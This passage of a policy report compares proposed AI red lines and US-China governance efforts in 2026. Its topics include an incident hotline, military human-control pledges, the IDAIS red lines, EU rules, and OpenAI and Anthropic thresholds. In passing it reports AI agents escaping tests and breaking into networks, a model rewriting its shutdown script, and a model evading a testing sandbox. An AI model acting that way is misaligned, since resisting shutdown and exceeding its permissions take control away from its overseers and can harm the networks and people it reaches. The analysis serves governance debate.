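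Neither side has published a definition of an incident. In a case like the break-ins of summer 2026, agents that an American developer is testing might escape and get into a hospital network in Chengdu. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses and be unable to tell a runaway experiment from an attack by the US military. For the channel to help, the developer would have to notice and tell Washington, an American official would have to judge the case serious enough to use the channel, and someone in Beijing would have to answer and believe the explanation.

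Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. China's AI rules do not yet require companies to report what their models do in internal tests, so Beijing may not learn of incidents that it would need to report to Washington.

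On the threshold, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu case would qualify only once patients were at risk. A warning an hour earlier would be more useful. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

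The hardest part may be convincing the other government that an incident was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A state that had deliberately attacked a hospital would also call it an accident. The developer's logs could help, but they might reveal how its model works. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

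Chinese expectations for the November AI dialogue were fairly ambitious. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to state television, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It called for the two sides to discuss what makes a risk major and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control (失控). It also called for them to settle which incidents a government must report, how fast and with what information, and what should follow if it fails to. Consequences for failing to report would make notification less of a courtesy and closer to an obligation. The proposed agenda also confirms that the two governments had no shared definition of loss of control when they agreed to warn each other about it.

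On 10 November, Bessent said he expected a lighter agenda, with the two sides exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices commits neither side to adopting them. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system.

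It is unclear whether the session took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set it for 27 November and that their teams had prepared in several rounds, online and in person. By early December, neither government was known to have announced that it had happened, or to have published a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline or a contact point. The two sides may have met quietly, or postponed the session until Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December.

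Neither agenda included the military understanding that Bessent described, and there is no other obvious forum for it. Officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November about crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November about unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves. Nothing reported from these meetings concerned AI. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy have no authority over military drones, so if the presidents want rules on which decisions a machine may take, these defence officials would have to write them.

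### Whether unverifiable promises are worth having

The obvious criticism is that nobody can verify compliance with the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Verification would be hard even if they had. An inspector can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but whether a person controls a drone depends on software and on habits inside a command post. An army could show inspectors software that waits for human approval and replace it afterwards.

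War on the Rocks accepts that the September arrangements have no verification or enforcement, but argues that they should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps by which rivals share information to avoid a war that neither wants. The article compares the arrangements to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline removed no warheads, but American leaders used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

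The article also acknowledges that states can easily drop such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement, and that the talks can become an end in themselves. But a treaty is unlikely, because states would struggle to detect cheating in a technology with so many civilian uses and would be reluctant to reveal what their systems can do. Chan, in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

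A good defence of the incident channel is that a hotline needs little verification, because each side finds out whether it works by using it. The two governments could test it every month and each record how long the other takes to answer. They could also rehearse the Chengdu case before it happens.

The defence works less well for promises about human control. Confidence-building measures usually tell the other side something it did not know, such as the date of an exercise or the size of a force, but a promise to keep people involved does not. War on the Rocks suggests that departures from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning, but someone has to be able to see them. From the outside, a strike an officer weighed for ten minutes looks the same as one a drone launched on its own. China and the United States could make the promise more informative by telling each other which kinds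 of decision a person must approve and how much time that person gets, even without letting anyone inspect the software.

The lack of checks also matters less when there is little temptation to cheat. No Chinese leader is likely to let a computer start a nuclear war, since the Party guards its command of the armed forces more closely than almost anything else. American presidents have similar reasons to keep the decision for themselves. The 2024 pledge therefore mostly commits the two governments to what they would want to do anyway, and they can probably trust each other to keep it without inspections.

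Drones and warning systems are different because speed is an advantage there. If Chinese commanders suspect that American drones no longer wait for approval, they will be reluctant to let their own drones wait, and American commanders will reason the same way. Each side could gradually give machines more freedom while still publicly calling for human control. A promise that nobody can check does little to prevent this, and Bessent's version would let both armies say that a human was involved.

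## How China's lines compare with those proposed elsewhere

China made its 2024 nuclear pledge jointly with another government, but nearly all the other proposed red lines come from scientists, campaigners, the European Union (EU) or the companies that build frontier models. Some red lines limit what people do with AI, such as a ban on using it to score citizens, while others limit what the system itself does, such as a ban on copying itself without permission. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls the second kind "behavioural red lines". China's binding rules mostly concern people and services, and it leaves the behaviour of AI systems largely to guidance.

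### The scientists' list from Beijing

Chinese and Western experts drew up the best-known list of behavioural red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #13* (2024), reports 24 signatories. Three had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who asked his own government for red lines two years later.

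Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- give substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
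- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The line on deception protects the other four, because a developer cannot test for dangerous abilities in a model that reliably hides them.

The line on copying can be hard to apply. In the Fudan test of December 2024, people approved the copying and helped with it, so the copying itself did not break the scientists' rule. But the rule is about what a model is able to do, and the test could not settle whether a model that can make a working copy on request could also make one unasked.

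The signatories also proposed a way to enforce their lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country whose rules fell short of a global standard would lose access to world markets. Unlike under China's filing system, the government would know about a training run even if the company never released the model.

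On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI. Enthusiasm at a conference is weak evidence of policy. The scientists may have had some influence, since six months later TC260 named self-copying and power-seeking among the risks in its first Framework, though it did not prohibit either.

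### The Global Call and its deadline

Campaigners then tried to get governments to commit to red lines. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed.

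The campaign has stronger Chinese support than its usual portrayal as Western would suggest. Yao and Xue signed, as did two research institutes in Beijing and Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops advanced models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual.

The organisers do not endorse particular lines because they want scientists and diplomats to negotiate them. Their examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on social scoring, and on developing systems that copy themselves without authorisation. Another example, the "termination principle", would forbid developing any AI system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it. This is the nearest foreign equivalent to China's "always under human control", and it is more useful to an engineer because developing such a system is an act that a developer could be told to stop.

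In the first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. Governments have since adopted language closer to the campaign's, but they have not agreed on any red line. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold the next in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

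On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders backed it and that the leaders of China, the United States, Britain and France were not among them. The backers want mandatory testing before deployment and possibly a UN institution that would bring governments together when a model passes a capability threshold, which they did not define.

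The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China takes nearly the opposite position on institutions. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that month that China wants the UN to play the main role, according to ETV Bharat. Supporting a UN role commits China to little while nobody has proposed a specific limit, so it remains unclear which red lines China would accept from the UN.

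By early December, the deadline was weeks away and no agreement was in sight. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had by then asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), which in effect moves the target to late 2027. Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva also ended without an accord on 21 November. Countries agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028, but Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they made no commitment to binding rules.

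### What Europe forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is already law. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their personality alone
- building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet
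- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases.

An amendment that took effect on 2 December 2026 added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The ban on social scoring applies only when a system rates people over time on their social behaviour or personality, and the score leads either to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A bank may still refuse a loan to someone who has missed repayments, but a city could not use AI to move a family down the queue for a school place because the parents had posted angry comments about the mayor.

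Article 5 does not mention AI that copies itself or resists its operators. Like China's measures of 2023, the AI Act mostly leaves research alone until a product reaches the market, and it exempts military uses. Other articles do apply to frontier models. The law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for these developers covers four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy uses the same term and almost the same four areas, so its drafters very probably had the European code in mind.

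### The thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

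One sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is that AI makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A regulator could at least try to measure this. TC260 says that AI shows a "self-accelerating" tendency but gives no such number.

OpenAI was studying self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards, but had not set thresholds for them. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. This weakness is similar to that of DeepSeek's moving tiers, although OpenAI attached conditions, such as announcing the change publicly. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so these levels may change.

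Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. The company also publishes reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the people they work for.

### The lines side by side

In the table, "guidance" includes non-binding proposals such as the scientists' statement. The column for the two American companies covers their capability thresholds but not the terms they set for customers.

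| Line against | Beijing statement | Global Call (examples) | EU Article 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic | China's official texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Guidance | Guidance | Absent | Absent | Guidance |
| Self-improvement | Guidance | Guidance | Absent | Voluntary pledge | Guidance |
| Deceiving overseers | Guidance | Absent | Absent | Voluntary pledge (Anthropic, in part) | Guidance |
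| Mass-casualty weapons | Guidance | Guidance | Absent | Voluntary pledge | Guidance; the content ban probably also applies |
| Cyberattack | Guidance | Guidance | Absent | Voluntary pledge (OpenAI) | Guidance |
| Nuclear launch by AI | Absent | Guidance | Absent | Absent | Voluntary pledge |
| Social scoring | Absent | Guidance | Binding ban | Absent | Guidance, through UNESCO |
| Political content | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding ban |

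The two binding bans in the table differ in ways that suit the governments that wrote them. European lawmakers were worried about authorities and companies that judge people. Chinese regulators, concerned with what people might read, forbade AI services to generate calls to subvert the state. Neither government started from the dangers the scientists listed.

On paper, China has agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics rejects both uses, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that all 193 member states adopted it. The recommendation is not binding, and the extensive use of AI surveillance by China's police suggests that it has had little effect there. China's social credit system does not directly contradict the EU ban on social scoring, since it consists largely of blacklists for specific offences. Chinese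 courts, for example, can stop people who defy a judgment from buying plane tickets. But the EU ban would probably apply if an AI system put people on such a list because of their general behaviour.

China's guidance covers more kinds of AI behaviour than the American companies' thresholds do. TC260 deals with self-copying and deception, for which OpenAI had no threshold. But OpenAI defined in advance how capable a model must be before particular duties apply, whereas TC260's Framework identifies risks without setting such thresholds.

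The American companies have no threshold for nuclear launch because they do not command missiles, but they can restrict how armed forces use their products. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites Anthropic, which in early 2026 refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. No Chinese developer is known to have refused the PLA in this way, and the Party's authority over companies would make a public refusal very risky.

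### When a model crosses a line

These texts would each apply differently to a model that copied itself onto a rented server without permission during a test. The model would clearly have crossed the scientists' first line, and under their plan the developer would have had to rule this out beforehand. Nobody has put that plan into effect, so the statement would only give people a reason to object.

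In the EU, Article 5 would not apply, but the developer of a very large model on the European market would have separate duties to deal with the danger and report a serious incident. In China, the company's ethics committee would probably have to review the project again, but the company would not have to tell the CAC, just as with the Shanghai model that rewrote its shutdown script. If the developer were DeepSeek, its own policy might stop it from publishing the weights.

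Europe's fines for acts that its law does forbid are much larger than China's. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million. The maximum fine under China's Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan. But Chinese regulators can suspend a service within days, which could be worse than either fine for a company that depends on one chatbot.

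OpenAI's framework is the only one of these texts under which crossing a line could stop development. For models at the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, as quoted in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

OpenAI has since had to apply this rule. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model, while limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI evidently judged its safeguards sufficient. Its own *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August the company had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. So a company can stop training for a while, but OpenAI's most serious red line turned out to be a condition for release rather than a lasting barrier,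 and OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever competitors did. It dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but any developer can use it, including those in China.

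### The proposal to pace the frontier

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that all developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, which The Indian Express summarised in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first was that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could speed up progress further. The second was that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, going well beyond the task they had been given. Amodei thought more capable agents could, within six to twelve months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Slowing down might give researchers a year or two to work on alignment, test models and study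 their inner workings.

He did not ask anyone to stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
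3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with China and other countries.

The third step came with conditions that Beijing was bound to dislike. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies should lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it.

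If American developers are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead shrinks to three months, and a second such year would put China ahead. If both work at half speed, the lead stays at nine months. Amodei therefore has a good reason to want China either included or held back by chip controls, but by joining, China would be agreeing to stay nine months behind.

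### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials and state media responded to the essay within two days. On 13 September the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to CNA, China Daily described the calls from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It added that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". Guo, of the foreign ministry, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day he said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China wanted safeguards strengthened promptly to stop AI from getting out of control.

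The official objections concerned who would set the pace and who would be left out, and Guo accepted that control could be lost. The state newspapers were less fair to Amodei, who had said that global pacing would require cooperation with China. A company that only wanted to hold China back would also have little reason to invite inspectors into its own offices.

Their suspicion is still reasonable. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to the computing power behind frontier models. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as pacing forced on China alone, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Relations were also bad that month because American security agencies had just accused Chinese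 developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. China's commerce ministry had already rejected a similar charge against the developer Moonshot, in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* describes as the first direct government response.

Some of Amodei's American critics shared Beijing's doubts about his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. He did not think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation and drew a different criticism from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier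 Essay*, he objected that even Anthropic's standard of safety remains "woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to match it is not enough.

The American government did not accept the proposal either. Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". It would be unfair to single out China for refusing to pace AI.

The two sides agreed more about the dangers than their exchange of insults suggested. Two days after Amodei warned about AI that helps to build its successors, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which also warns of recursive self-improvement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted by The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume". Both countries' models have also caused trouble. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, CNA reported.

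*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. They include Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". MIRI is an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI. The collection is useful, but MIRI chose the encouraging quotations, and none of them commits China to delaying a model.

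Embedded evaluators would be a more practical test of common ground. China has not proposed anything similar. It could probably place its own inspectors in Chinese laboratories easily, given the Party's position in large companies. But Americans would have little reason to trust their reports, and Chinese leaders would doubt those of American evaluators at Anthropic. Neither government is likely to let the other's experts into a frontier laboratory. For narrow questions, such as whether a developer had tested its shutdown mechanism, both might accept evaluators from countries that neither regards as a rival.

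### The chatbot delay of 2023

In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Several competitors launched at the same time. This delay is the best counterexample to the belief that China would never slow down, which underlies much of the American opposition to pacing.

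This disproves the simplest version of the claim. The companies were under great pressure to respond to ChatGPT, but the government still made them wait more than five months. It was also willing to stop products watched around the world until it was satisfied with the rules.

But two things limited the harm that waiting did to Chinese companies. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, so Baidu did not lose its home market to OpenAI while it waited. All the Chinese companies also had to wait for the same regulator, so none gained much on the others. The government mainly wanted to control what chatbots said about politics, which it regards as vital to its own survival. It has not yet shown the same willingness to wait over a danger like loss of control, where the harm is less certain and foreign competitors would carry on.

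The companies delayed products but kept developing models. Baidu announced Ernie 3.5 in June 2023, before Ernie Bot was open to the public, and Ernie 4.0 that October. A launch delay protects the public from a bad product, but, like the filing system, it does little about a model that escapes during testing. It can also give engineers more time to train models.

A halt to training would also be harder to order. Anyone can see whether a chatbot is on sale, but a training run takes place inside a data centre, so the CAC would first need to find out that it existed. The company would lose the abilities the model would have gained from training as well as a few months of sales, and each month of delay would make it harder to compete with American developers.

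China has stopped research before. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, a court sent him to prison, and in 2021 the legislature made implanting edited embryos a crime. That line bans a specific act and carries a penalty. It was easy to draw because almost all scientists condemned the experiment and no industry depended on it. A line against training better AI models would be harder to draw, since large companies depend on that work and the government encourages it.

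### "AI Plus" and the frontier

The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is the strongest evidence that China is in a hurry to adopt AI. In it, the State Council sets an adoption target for agents and smart devices of 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in fields from scientific research and manufacturing to public services. The latest Five-Year Plan also makes AI adoption a main development strategy, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and lower rents. The AI Plus policy's paragraph on safety lists only opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination as risks.

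However, "AI Plus" aims to spread AI through the economy, which a country could do quickly while slowing work at the frontier. A factory that uses AI to inspect car parts does not need a model capable of finding unknown flaws in a power grid. China could in principle meet its 2030 target with existing models, or with slightly better and cheaper ones. The policy therefore does not prove that China would never pause frontier training.

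Local officials who have promised growth from AI will not welcome a pause on the best models, and companies that have rebuilt their work around agents will want better ones. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted by The News International, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and thinks China is definitely not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies. His wording does not rule out a pause that China helped design, or one that it imposed after an accident.

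Su thinks China's central authority over infrastructure and business might let it respond to an emergency better than the United States. The government could order a data centre to shut down without waiting for a court. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, however, doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control. Authority helps only if officials know which data centre is running the model and what went wrong. If China required developers to register their largest training runs, as the scientists recommended in Beijing in 2024, officials would at least know where to send a shutdown order.
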